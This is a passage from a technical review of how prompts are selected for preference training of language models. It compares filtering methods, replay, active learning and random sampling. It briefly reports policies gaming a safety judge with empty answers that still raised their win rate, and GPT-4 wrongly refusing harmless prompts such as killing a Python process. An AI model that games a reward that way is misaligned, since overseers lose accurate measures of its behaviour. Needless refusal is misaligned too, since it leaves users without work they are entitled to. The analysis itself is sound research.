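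Selection rules tend to leave out rare prompts, which have little effect on average scores. They also tend to leave out safety prompts, because a short refusal can look like a bad response.

### Easy questions with short answers

Preference variance can be low even when the answers are bad. A policy that always claimed to be human would have the same low variance as one that always told the truth.

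RIP drops many easy prompts for another reason. Its best filter on WildChat requires even the worst response to a prompt to have at least 1,878 characters, which rules out almost any question with a short correct answer. RIP removed one cluster of 646 requests for a very short reply to a chat message. Yu and colleagues suggest that such replies are too generic for the policy to learn much from, but users who ask for short replies still want them to be good.

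On WildBench, RIP raised the score by 4.3 to 4.9 points on creative tasks, planning, mathematics and coding, but by only 1.6 points on requests for information. Many of those requests have short answers, so the length test could explain the smaller gain, although no experiment isolates its effect.

Easy prompts can lose influence even without a selection rule. According to *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, GRPO and other popular algorithms already give less weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Such prompts can still be useful in reinforcement learning because they keep the policy close to the reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The rewards gave the updates no direction,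 so the penalty for moving away from the reference model dominated them. A developer who removes easy prompts also removes this restraint on how the policy answers them.

### How likely is a sample to catch a rare failure?

A prompt can look easy because the policy rarely fails on it. If each response is harmful with probability $p$, the chance of finding at least one harmful response among $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$.

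If a harmful response always loses to a safe one and responses of the same kind tie, two random responses to the prompt differ in kind with probability $2p(1-p)$. When they differ, the win probability is one half away from its average, a squared difference of $\tfrac14$. The prompt's PVar is therefore $2p(1-p) \times \tfrac14 = p(1-p)/2$.

| Harmful responses | Chance of at least one among 5 | Chance of at least one among 64 | PVar |
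|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | nearly 100% | 0.125 |
| 10% | 41% | 99.9% | 0.045 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 47% | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% | 0.0005 |

Guo and colleagues sample five responses per prompt. If a model fails on 1% of its responses to a prompt, a developer who samples five would see no failures 95% of the time and estimate a PVar of zero. The developer would need 299 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Even then, ranking by PVar would not select the prompt, because its true PVar is only 2% of the maximum.

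When a prompt's 64 responses include the failure, which happens 47% of the time, RIP probably drops the prompt because its worst response is so bad. Otherwise the prompt may pass, but its training pair contains no failure. In both cases, the policy gets no label that trains it to avoid the harmful response.

A 1% failure rate can be serious, because someone who submits the same dangerous request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Labelling random pairs would be a wasteful fix, since only about one pair in 50 would contain both a harmful response and a safe one. The developer could instead generate many responses, use a safety classifier to find suspected failures, and collect labels only for pairs that include one.

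### Topics too small to affect an average

A topic that makes up 0.5% of use would account for about four of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. If the policy went from winning all four comparisons to losing all four, its win rate would fall by half a percentage point, far less than the standard error of a single score. Yu and colleagues chose RIP's cut-offs using 470 validation prompts. About two of those would be on such a topic, so cut-offs chosen this way depend almost entirely on common requests.

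Even the tag filter that Yu and colleagues used to increase variety ignored the rarest topics, since its best version counted only tags that appeared more than six times. A rare tag can be a real subject that few users happened to ask about. Market failure, for example, is a standard topic in economics, but its tag appeared only once or twice in WildChat, and Yu and colleagues argue that such tags may not be valid categories.

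The reward model may also be less accurate on rare topics, because it has learned from few labels on them. Random errors would spread out a prompt's scores and raise its PVar, making it more likely to be selected, while scores that are too low would make RIP drop it. Yu and colleagues do not report ArmoRM's accuracy by topic, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Harm to smaller groups of users would be just as hard to see. Yu and colleagues excluded non-English prompts and did not break down their results by user group. Guo and colleagues tested their policies only on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a policy's overall win rate could rise even if its responses got worse for a minority of users.

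### RIP removed every prompt judged unsafe

Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each of their 20,000 WildChat prompts three times, and counted a prompt as unsafe if GPT-4 declined on safety grounds at least once. By this definition, 12.27% of the pool was unsafe, or about 2,450 prompts.

| Filter | Share of prompts judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| None | 12.27% |
| Small reward gap | 8.07% |
| High reward for the rejected response | 0.04% |
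| Long rejected response | 0.02% |
| All three | 0.00% |

The tests of the rejected response removed almost all of the prompts that were filtered out. Yu and colleagues explain that rejected responses to unsafe prompts are usually short and earn low rewards. "I can't help with that" has fewer than 30 characters, so a single refusal like this among 64 responses is enough for a prompt to fail the length test, whether or not refusing is right.

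The definition of unsafe probably includes some harmless prompts. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" 10% of the time. It would then have a 27% chance of refusing at least once in three attempts, which would make the prompt count as unsafe. RIP also removed the comic-story requests that Llama seemed reluctant to answer. Labels on both these prompts and dangerous ones could teach a policy when to refuse and when not to, but a developer who drops both kinds gives it no training in telling them apart.

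Yu and colleagues count the removal of unsafe prompts as a benefit, which is defensible because their rewards were not explicitly constrained by safety. If ArmoRM scored a detailed harmful answer higher than a refusal, training on that pair would make the policy more dangerous, and dropping the prompt would prevent this. But Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already learned to refuse some requests, and further training without unsafe prompts could weaken that behaviour.

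Yu and colleagues write that safety could improve in the best case, but they leave safety evaluation to future work, so their results don't show how RIP affected the policy's safety. They also suggest filtering with reward models built only for safety.

Choosing prompts by PVar removes safety prompts once the policy usually refuses them, although a developer may still want to protect those refusals. In the simple calculation above, the PVar of a prompt such as "How to hack a computer?" falls from 0.125 when half the responses are harmful to 0.005 when 1% are.

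### Do policies forget what they no longer practise?

The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes a fine-tuned version of Nemotron 3 Super, warns that language models can lose general abilities, reasoning skills or safety when they train on new tasks. Forgetting can also happen within a single set of tasks. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. They called a prompt mastered if every sampled response was correct. When they later retested the policy on mastered prompts, it gave both right and wrong answers in 269 of 1,275 retests (21%).

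Some of these reviews may reflect chance. A policy that solves a problem 97% of the time will get eight out of eight attempts right in only 78% of cases. A prompt could therefore be "mastered" once and "forgotten" the next time without any change in the policy.

Qin and colleagues provide better evidence from another experiment, in which runs from the same checkpoint returned the same mastered prompts to training either at once or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the fewer of these prompts the policy still solved in all 16 attempts. They attribute this to updates from other prompts, which change parameters that the mastered prompts also depend on.

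Preference training might cause more or less forgetting than this. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes substantially less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, mainly because it trains on the policy's own responses. DPO might get some of this protection if the policy has just generated the response pairs, and less if other models did.

It is also uncertain how quickly a neglected prompt becomes useful again. *Act Only When It Pays* reports that prompts that provide no learning signal in one pass through the data usually provide none in the next few, so skipping them for a while may do little harm. But Wu and colleagues found many changes in prompts' usefulness over 500 training steps. A developer could account for both results by skipping such prompts briefly and then testing them again.

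### Replaying solved prompts

Qin and colleagues use this approach in a method called ReMind:

1. When the policy masters a prompt, the prompt joins a queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth step, prompts from the front of the queue replace 10% of the new ones in the batch.
3. The policy answers the queued prompts again and trains on the results as usual.
4. Prompts that it still solves every time leave the queue, and the others go to the back.

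An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts images averaged 57.9 over eight benchmarks before training, 60.3 after GRPO and 64.1 after GRPO with ReMind. Reviewed prompts make up only about 2% of training, and raising that share to 4% or 10% brought no further gain. ReMind also added 1.5 points to VCRL, a stronger baseline that uses a curriculum.

The gain is surprisingly large. If about a fifth of reviews produce mixed results, only about 0.4% of training prompts provide a corrective signal, yet the total improvement over the untrained model is more than twice as large. The prompts were also not very easy, since the training set contained only questions another model had failed four times. The result supports reviewing solved problems but provides little evidence about simple questions, such as whether the policy is an AI.

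Replay has also worked in supervised fine-tuning. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model trained on repeated solutions dropped an extra 13.1 points after further training. When 6.25% of each batch came from the model's own earlier training texts, the extra drop was 1.1 points, which could be noise. The experiment did not test replay under harsher fine-tuning.

Replaying the prompts with the strongest learning signal seems to speed up early training rather than prevent forgetting. *Prompt replay* (2026) reports that this raised accuracy faster at first, but the ordinary run eventually caught up. A developer who wants to prevent forgetting has to replay prompts that look unproductive.

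### Some prompts are not worth labelling

Giving more labels to neglected prompts can also waste those labels. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active-learning methods, which choose the examples people label next, on answering questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, none of the methods consistently beat random selection, and some did worse.

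Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on a whole dataset and recorded its confidence in the right answer to each question throughout training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low and the model never learned the answer. The active-learning methods still chose many of these questions first because they looked uncertain or unusual, while random selection included them only in proportion to their share of the pool.

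The researchers inspected 100 of these questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. Some required reading text in the image, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others needed outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The question "What is on the shelf?" had no single right answer because the shelf held several things.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly unlearnable questions, active learning matched the accuracy of random selection with one-third to one-half as many labels. Removing only 25% or 10% helped less. A developer could not use this procedure to save labels, because it requires labels for the whole pool. The procedure may also remove easy questions, because the researchers ranked questions by the model's average confidence multiplied by how much that confidence varied, and this product is low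 for questions the model always answers correctly. If at most 30% of the pool was unlearnable, unlearnable questions made up at most 60% of the half removed.

Whether a prompt is learnable also depends on the model. Current models can read text in images, so many of the questions that wasted labels in 2021 would now be useful. If a model's answers to a prompt haven't improved after repeated labeling, a developer could drop the prompt, record it, and try it again with the next model. Rewriting a prompt that has no single right answer would help more than waiting for the next model.

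### Learning from prompts without spread

Another remedy is to change the training algorithm so that a prompt can teach the policy something even when all its responses earn the same reward. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, found that such prompts made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch when they trained Qwen models on mathematics with GRPO. Their method, RL-ZVP, treats other prompts as GRPO does, but gives each token $t$ of response $i$ the following weight when all the responses are right or all are wrong:

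$$\hat A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \alpha\, H_{i,t} & \text{all right} \\ -\alpha\,\big(\max_k H_{i,k} - H_{i,t}\big) & \text{all wrong} \end{cases}$$

$H_{i,t}$ is the policy's uncertainty about which token to write at that point, measured as entropy, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the effect. Suppose a response has one token with an entropy of 2.0, where the policy chooses how to approach the problem, and another with an entropy of 0.1, where the next word is almost certain. If every response to the prompt is right, the two tokens' weights are $2.0\alpha$ and $0.1\alpha$, so training mainly reinforces the choice of approach. If every response is wrong and 2.0 is the highest entropy in this one, the weights are 0 and $-1.9\alpha$. Training then makes the policy less likely to repeat the response but doesn't penalize the choice of approach, so the policy can still explore there.

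Le and colleagues compared RL-ZVP with dynamic sampling, which discards prompts without spread. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Responses generated | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same as RL-ZVP | 31.1 | 49.9 |
| Dynamic sampling | Same as RL-ZVP | 30.6 | 35.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 3 to 5 times as many | 32.9 | 49.6 |
| RL-ZVP | Baseline | 33.9 | 55.1 |

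The larger model gained 5.2 points over GRPO, including 8.6 points on one benchmark. Other researchers reported weaker results for RL-ZVP. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with images, it beat GRPO by 1.6 points, while ReMind beat GRPO by 3.8. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) reports that its own method, CPO, did 3.2% better on average than RL-ZVP when both trained only on prompts without reward spread. It argues that its estimate of whether each token is correct is a more reliable guide than uncertainty to which tokens deserve credit.

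Other methods try to get more from the sampled responses. *EchoRL* (2026) gives the policy extra training on an uncertain part of a successful response. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the randomness of sampling based on a prompt's history, so that the prompt's responses may start to differ again. More random sampling might also expose a rare harmful answer, though users might never see that answer at normal settings.

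These methods depend on knowing whether the answers are right. A program could check whether every response to "Are you an AI assistant?" is truthful, and RL-ZVP could then reinforce the truthful ones. For advice or poems, a developer would have to decide what reward is good enough, and rewards learned from comparisons do not provide a threshold that applies across prompts.

### Setting labels aside

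The simplest protection is to reserve some labels for prompts that a rule would not choose. Suppose a developer can buy 10,000 labels, and 5% of the pool consists of dangerous requests that the policy nearly always refuses. Ranking by PVar might select none of them. Using 1,000 of the labels on randomly drawn prompts would add about 50 dangerous requests, while reserving those 1,000 labels for dangerous requests would add 1,000.

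A random slice of prompts can include topics that nobody thought to list, but it is a weak safeguard for very rare ones. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the pool, 1,000 random prompts will miss it 37% of the time. The slice is more useful for checking the selection rule, since the developer can measure how the policy does on ordinary prompts that the rule rejected. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues tested a mixture of selected and random prompts.

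Wu and colleagues build a small amount of random selection into HIVE. A prompt's history-based score never falls below 0.01, no matter how often its responses all earn the same reward, and HIVE separately adjusts how likely prompts that were too easy and prompts that were too hard are to return. But a returning prompt must also pass HIVE's test of uncertainty about the prompt's own words, which a short, predictable question such as "Are you an AI assistant?" might fail every time.

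The Olmo 3 recipe already includes a share of safety prompts. Bai and colleagues found that labels on helpfulness do not teach a reward model to judge harm, which is a reason to keep that share. But reserving a share does not help much if the developer fills it using the same rule. Ranking safety prompts by PVar would again leave out those that the policy usually refuses, so the developer should choose at least part of the share at random. Safety data did, however, lower the average benchmark score in the Olmo developers' fine-tuning tests.

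A separate safety test on policies trained with and without RIP would show whether removing every unsafe prompt helped or did harm. The test would need both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a policy that refuses everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests alone. If a policy gives no harmful answer to 300 randomly chosen dangerous requests, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such requests.

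## Does the choice of prompts matter more than the choice of responses?

A developer can improve preference data by replacing the prompts or by comparing different responses to them. Studies that tried both disagree about which helps more. Yu and colleagues gained far more on AlpacaEval 2 from filtering prompts than from changing the response pairs, but He and colleagues gained more than twice as much from their rules about responses as from their rule about prompts.

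### What would a fair comparison look like?

A fair test needs four training runs with the same number of labelled pairs. Let $Y(s,q)$ be the resulting benchmark score, where $s$ is 1 if a rule selects the prompts and 0 if they are a random draw, and $q$ is 1 for an improved way of pairing responses and 0 for the ordinary one. The two effects are

$$\text{prompts: } Y(1,0)-Y(0,0), \qquad \text{responses: } Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)$$

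The fourth run, $Y(1,1)$, shows whether the gains are additive. If both rules remove the same bad pairs, the joint gain will be smaller than the sum of the separate gains.

The experiments in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) are suited to measuring the effect of response choice. Each prompt comes with five responses graded from best to worst, so the researchers can vary the quality of the paired responses without changing the prompt. They also average results over three training runs with different random seeds.

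The size of each effect depends on the alternatives being compared. In He and colleagues' experiments, high-scoring pairs beat low-scoring ones by more than nine points, but preferring high-scoring pairs added only 1.36 points to a recipe that already worked. Comparing the best responses with the worst therefore makes the choice of responses look more important than it would be in practice.

### Filtering prompts or changing pairs

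Yu and colleagues tested changes to the responses and to the prompts, using WildChat prompts. Replacing each prompt's worst response with the one at the 25th percentile of reward barely changed the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which went from 48.4% to 48.2%. Filtering the prompts with RIP raised it from 48.4% to 57.8%, and the gain was at least as large when the training set stayed the same size.

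The filtered set takes more computation, though. If RIP keeps 23% of prompts, a developer has to score about 5.6 million responses to get 20,000 pairs, compared with 1.3 million without the filter.

Prompts had less of an advantage on Arena-Hard and WildBench, where changing the pairs brought more than half of RIP's gain.

Sampling more responses also improved the results less than filtering did. On the validation prompts, going from eight responses per prompt to 64 raised the average ArmoRM score from 0.1821 to 0.1831, while filtering with eight responses raised it to 0.1860.

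Yu and colleagues also combined prompt filters with the new pairing rule. This is close to the four-run test, except that the filtered sets were smaller. The table gives ArmoRM scores on the validation prompts.

| Prompts | Best against worst | Best against 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1830 | 0.1842 |
| Filtered by reward of the rejected response | 0.1880 | 0.1868 |
| Filtered by reward gap | 0.1854 | 0.1860 |

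Filtering by the rejected response's reward added 0.0050 with the original pairs but only 0.0026 with the new ones. If the filter worked only by removing bad prompts, the gain should have been about the same with both sets of pairs. Part of the gain probably came from removing very poor rejected responses, which the new pairing rule also avoids. But the differences are small, and Yu and colleagues give no standard errors for them.

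### A prompt filter also selects pairs

RIP filters prompts based on the same responses that it then uses for training. Suppose a pool has 1,000 equally clear prompts, and the policy gives a terrible answer to each of them 1% of the time. With 64 responses per prompt, about 470 prompts will have at least one terrible answer, and a filter on the worst response will drop them. None of the pairs from the remaining 530 prompts will contain a terrible answer, compared with 47% of the pairs in the full pool, so training may go better even though the remaining prompts are no better than the dropped ones.

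A developer could remove this confound as follows:

1. Sample responses to every prompt, score them and apply the filter.
2. Throw those responses away.
3. Sample new responses for the prompts that passed, and for a random set of prompts of the same size.
4. Pair the new responses in both sets by the same rule, chosen in advance.
5. Label the pairs, preferably with people or a different reward model, and train one policy on each set.

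In the example, about 47% of the prompts that passed would now have a terrible answer, the same as in the random set, and the filter's advantage would disappear. Any gain that remains must come from the prompts. The prompts could still produce that gain through their responses, because an unclear prompt may lead to terrible answers every time the policy responds to it. The developer could check this by repeating the test with pairs matched on the rewards of both responses.

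Yu and colleagues did not run this control, but they came close with a version of Self-RIP, their method of writing new prompts from filtered examples. This version omits the final filter, so neither the new prompts nor their responses are filtered. Models trained on these prompts still scored 4.5 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.2 higher on Arena-Hard than models trained on prompts written from unfiltered examples. Lucky pairs cannot explain this gain, so it is the best evidence that RIP finds better prompts.

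The advantage on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 0.9 points when the policy had 256 filtered prompts as examples instead of 4,538. Filtering the generated prompts as well added 8.9 points with the smaller set of examples and 6.6 with the larger one, but the same confound could have contributed to those gains.

Conversely, filtering responses can also remove prompts. If a developer keeps only pairs whose chosen response scores at least 8 out of 9, every prompt that no model answered well drops out. He et al. used such a rule, so some of the benefit they attribute to better responses may come from removing bad prompts. HelpSteer2 has only one pair per prompt, so removing a pair also removes its prompt, and RIP's gain of 9.4 points there can't be attributed to either kind of filtering.

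### Repairing prompts or responses

Lee and colleagues compared their method of repairing weak prompts with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises responses. They also tried two simpler changes to the prompts, rewording them and adding chain-of-thought instructions to reason step by step. All results are for Llama 3 8B after DPO.

| Change to the data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval 2, plain (%) | MT-Bench win rate (%) |
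|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 5.9 | 39.7 |
| Responses refined | 11.8 | 7.3 | 38.1 |
| Prompts reworded | 9.8 | 4.8 | 33.8 |
| Chain-of-thought instructions added | 9.4 | 4.8 | 30.6 |
| Weak prompts repaired | 18.8 | 8.9 | 47.8 |

Repairing prompts worked better than refining responses on all three measures, but the other two changes to the prompts did worse than leaving them alone. The table therefore supports one way of changing prompts over one way of changing responses, but provides little evidence about prompts and responses in general.

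The repair loop has a similar confound. It stops once both responses score well enough, so a weak prompt gets up to three more chances to produce a good pair by luck. A fair control would resample responses to the original prompt just as often. Luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because rewriting every prompt once, with no reward threshold, worked at least as well.

The size of the advantage is less certain. When a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model did the repairs instead of GPT-4o, the length-controlled win rate was 19.0%, against 17.6% for the original prompts in that experiment. This gain of 1.4 points is much smaller than the 6.9 points gained with GPT-4o's repairs.

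### Where did AIR's gains come from?

He et al. built a recipe one rule at a time, using 14,000 pairs at each step. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the model scored 34.03 before preference training.

| Rule added | What it changes | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary preference data) | | 40.37 | |
| Score each response separately | Labels | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Moderate score gaps | Responses | 42.60 | 0.45 |
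| High scores | Responses | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Responses from the policy and other models | Responses | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Low variance across models | Prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

The three rules about responses added 2.46 points together. The one rule about prompts added 1.07 points, more than either of the two weakest response rules added alone.

The order of the steps affects how much credit each rule gets. The prompt rule came last, so it was credited only with the improvement beyond what the earlier rules had achieved. Prompts with low variance may also tend to have high-scoring responses, in which case the earlier rule for high scores had already produced some of the benefit. Dividing the credit fairly between labels, responses and prompts would require training on all eight combinations of the three, but He and colleagues trained on only four.

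Their cleanest evidence on responses comes from a separate experiment in which every version used four pairs per prompt with the same distribution of score gaps. Pairing one response from the policy with one from another model scored 1.38 points higher than using only other models' responses, and 2.56 points higher than using only the policy's own.

A bad choice of responses can also undo the benefit of training. When every chosen response came from other models and every rejected one from the policy, DPO lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 16.9 to 15.9, whereas the mixed pairs raised it to 29.4. He and colleagues suggest that the first set-up teaches the policy to avoid its own outputs. None of the prompt rules in these studies did comparable damage.

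*Tulu 3* (2024) also found that responses matter when the prompts stay the same. It reused the prompts from HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref but replaced the responses and labels with new ones from its own pipeline, and the new data gave better results. The labels probably contributed less than the responses, because labels from five different judge models on the same 10,000 prompts and responses led to average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. But this test compared only language models as judges, and some of the original labels came from people.

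### More prompts or more responses per prompt?

A developer collecting 55,000 labels could get five for each of 11,000 prompts or 40 for each of 1,375. Hou and colleagues compared these approaches on mathematics questions. They trained one series of reward models on all 11,000 questions, with 5 to 40 solutions per question, and another on 1,375 to 11,000 questions, with 40 solutions per question. For the same number of labels, more questions always gave a better reward model. The advantage was larger when the reward model picked the best of 64 solutions than when it picked the best of four.

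Survey statisticians have a formula that explains why. If a developer collects $m$ labels on each prompt and the information in them has a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ labels are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, 55,000 labels are worth about 30,600 when spread over 11,000 prompts and 6,250 when concentrated on 1,375.

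*Tulu 3* reports a similar pattern for DPO. Performance rose noticeably on several measures as the number of unique prompts grew. The developers then expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and 383,000 by making more pairs from the four responses to each prompt, without adding new prompts. On average, the largest set did about as well as the smallest, and scores on AlpacaEval and two other benchmarks fell slightly.

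This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the extra pairs contained no new responses or judgements. GPT-4 had already rated all four responses, and those ratings determine the winner of all six possible pairs. Some of the extra pairs also compare the third-best response with the worst, so the policy learns to imitate a mediocre answer. Collecting labels on newly sampled responses might work better.

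In DPO, prompts that the model had not seen during supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than prompts it had seen, but the best mixture contained both.

In reinforcement learning, sampling more responses takes more computation but no more labels. Hou and colleagues sampled 1 to 16 responses per prompt with PPO. They kept the number of updates constant, so the runs with 16 responses used four times as much data as those with four. Most of the improvement came between one and four responses. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average over five benchmarks rose from 50.7 before training to 52.3 with four responses and 53.0 with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with four and 53.6 with 16. On AlignBench, a test of general chat, scores dropped significantly with 16. Adding more prompts also had little effect.

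### In which pipelines do prompts matter more?

The choice of prompts probably matters more than the choice of responses when the prompts come from raw chat logs and the policy writes all the responses. Such logs contain many broken prompts, and the choice of response pairs is limited to what one model produces. Yu and colleagues' results support this strongly on AlpacaEval 2 and less clearly on Arena-Hard and WildBench. But the results come from one team, and the comparison between choosing prompts and choosing response pairs used only one 8-billion-parameter policy.

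The choice of responses seems to matter at least as much as the choice of prompts when the responses come from many models of different strength. A developer then has a wide choice of good and bad answers to each prompt, and some combinations leave the policy worse than no training would. It is unknown how much of AIR's advantage for responses would remain if the prompt rule were applied first.

The evidence favours training a reward model on more prompts rather than more responses per prompt. The controlled comparison covers only mathematics, so this is less certain for advice or creative writing, where people disagree about what makes an answer good.

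None of these experiments divided a budget for new human labels between prompts and responses. People are less consistent than a reward model, and a second label on the same prompt can correct a mistake in the first. With human labels, it may therefore be better to collect more labels per prompt.

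## Do selection rules beat a random draw of prompts?

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels could label 10,000 prompts drawn at random instead of using a selection rule. This takes no computation, and the sample covers common topics in proportion to their share of the pool. Some rules have beaten random sampling. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance did better than a random half, and RIP did better than random sampling on WildChat. But in a direct test with recent models in 2026, an active-learning rule had no consistent advantage over random sampling and took about 20 times as long. The price of labels also matters, because screening a pool can cost more than having a model label all of it.

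### Ranking prompts by the policy's uncertainty

The rule in that test comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Their method, Active Preference Learning (APL), is designed for DPO and works in rounds. The full version has four steps:

1. It draws a large batch of prompts at random, and the policy answers each one eight times.
2. It keeps the prompts with the highest predictive entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its response.
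3. The policy writes two responses to each remaining prompt, and APL keeps the 128 pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward.
4. GPT-4 labels these pairs, and the policy trains on all the labels so far, starting again from its original parameters.

The entropy estimate is the average negative log-probability of the $N$ sampled responses:

$$\hat H(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^{(n)}\mid x)$$

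Muldrew and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so longer responses raise the entropy estimate. A 20-token response with an average loss of 1.0 per token gives an entropy of 20, while a 200-token response with an average loss of 0.3 gives 60, even though the policy is more certain per token in the longer response. The ranking may therefore favour prompts that call for long answers.

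The third step is meant to find pairs that the policy confidently ranks in the wrong order, because these have the largest weight in the DPO update. If a pair's implicit rewards differ by 2, its weight is 0.88 when the policy's ranking is wrong and 0.12 when it is right, compared with 0.5 for a tie. Pairs with a large difference therefore have a higher average weight than ties only if the policy ranks more than half of them wrongly.

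Muldrew and colleagues tested the parts of the rule separately on two tasks, completing film reviews in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. The policies had about 800 million parameters. The table shows win rates against the untrained policy for reviews and against human-written summaries for posts. Each win rate is an average over nine runs, with a standard error of 0.4 to 1.2 points.

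| Task and number of labels | Random (%) | Entropy only (%) | Reward difference only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 256 | 76 | 74 | 82 | 81 |
| Reviews, 512 | 84 | 84 | 87 | 89 |
| Reviews, 768 | 88 | 89 | 90 | 92 |
| Summaries, 256 | 55 | 57 | 56 | 55 |
| Summaries, 512 | 56 | 58 | 60 | 59 |

Choosing prompts by reward difference raised the win rate by 1 to 6 points over a random draw. On reviews, 512 labels chosen this way did nearly as well as 768 random ones. After the first 128 labels, there was no clear difference between the rules. This was expected, because every implicit reward is zero before training, so reward difference can't rank the first prompts.

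Entropy, the only part of the rule that ranks prompts without using a particular pair of responses, did little better than a random draw. It also took a lot of computation. For summaries, the full rule sampled about 65,500 responses to rank the prompts for each batch of 128 labels. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the reward difference alone.

### A test with newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the full two-part rule with random sampling in online DPO, where the policy keeps generating new responses as it trains. The experiments used three sets of 10,000 examples, two from Anthropic's HH-RLHF (one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness) and one from UltraFeedback. The policies were Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, each fine-tuned on example answers before DPO.

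The labels came from judges of very different quality. DeBERTa is a small, older reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 a strong recent one, and Beaver-7B a reward model for safety. The researchers also used GPT-5 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. They trained each combination three times and measured two things:

- the win rate against the policy before DPO, according to the same judge that gave the labels
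- the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning

Across the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge, random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 and active selection in 10. With judges from the GPT-5 family, random sampling had the higher rate in all six comparisons. The table gives the random result first in each cell.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
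|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 / 78.5 | +0.06 / +1.18 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 / 66.4 | +0.48 / +0.71 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5 mini | Gemma 2B | 68.5 / 65.1 | +0.33 / +0.79 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.7 / 49.0 | +0.09 / +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1 / 51.6 | −0.09 / −0.06 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 nano | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4 / 49.1 | +0.31 / −0.04 |

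Most of these gaps in win rate are several times the standard deviation between runs. With GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano as judges, active selection left the policy slightly worse than before DPO. On harmlessness, though, active selection gave higher benchmark accuracy for all three policies.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One cycle of choosing data and training on it took 180.93 seconds on an H200 chip, compared with 8.95 seconds for random sampling.

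Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining already gives modern models most of the knowledge they need, so almost any sample of their own responses is informative enough. They did not compare models with stronger and weaker pretraining to test this.

### Did active selection prevent collapses?

On harmlessness with Beaver as the judge, Gemma 2B lost an average of 9.55 points of benchmark accuracy under random sampling and gained 0.06 under active selection. The standard deviations were 15.90 and 0.36 points, respectively. These figures would be consistent with one of the three random runs losing nearly 30 points while the other two barely changed. If one of the six runs was going to collapse regardless of the selection rule, there was a 50% chance that it would be a random run.

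The same pattern appeared with DeBERTa as the judge, so chance is less likely to be the explanation. Gemma lost 12.35 points under random sampling and 0.39 under active selection, while Llama lost 11.54 points under random sampling and 0.88 under active selection. But on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, Llama lost 9.42 points under active selection and gained 1.11 under random sampling. Average accuracy fell by more than five points in seven of the 27 combinations under random sampling and in three of the 27 under active selection.

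A better judge seems to be a more reliable remedy. With GPT-5 judges, no policy lost more than 0.1 points on average under either rule, although some of these runs also used a lower learning rate.

Win rates did not reveal the collapses. In one Gemma run with Beaver as the judge, answers averaged 206 characters at first. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, so a safety judge may score it higher than a real one.

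### How far does the negative result reach?

Oh and colleagues tested one selection method on two data sources, with policies of at most 7 billion parameters. They note that larger models might leave even less room for selection to help, or might behave differently. They also changed the prompts and the pairs together, so active selection could have chosen better prompts but lost the advantage by choosing worse pairs, or the reverse.

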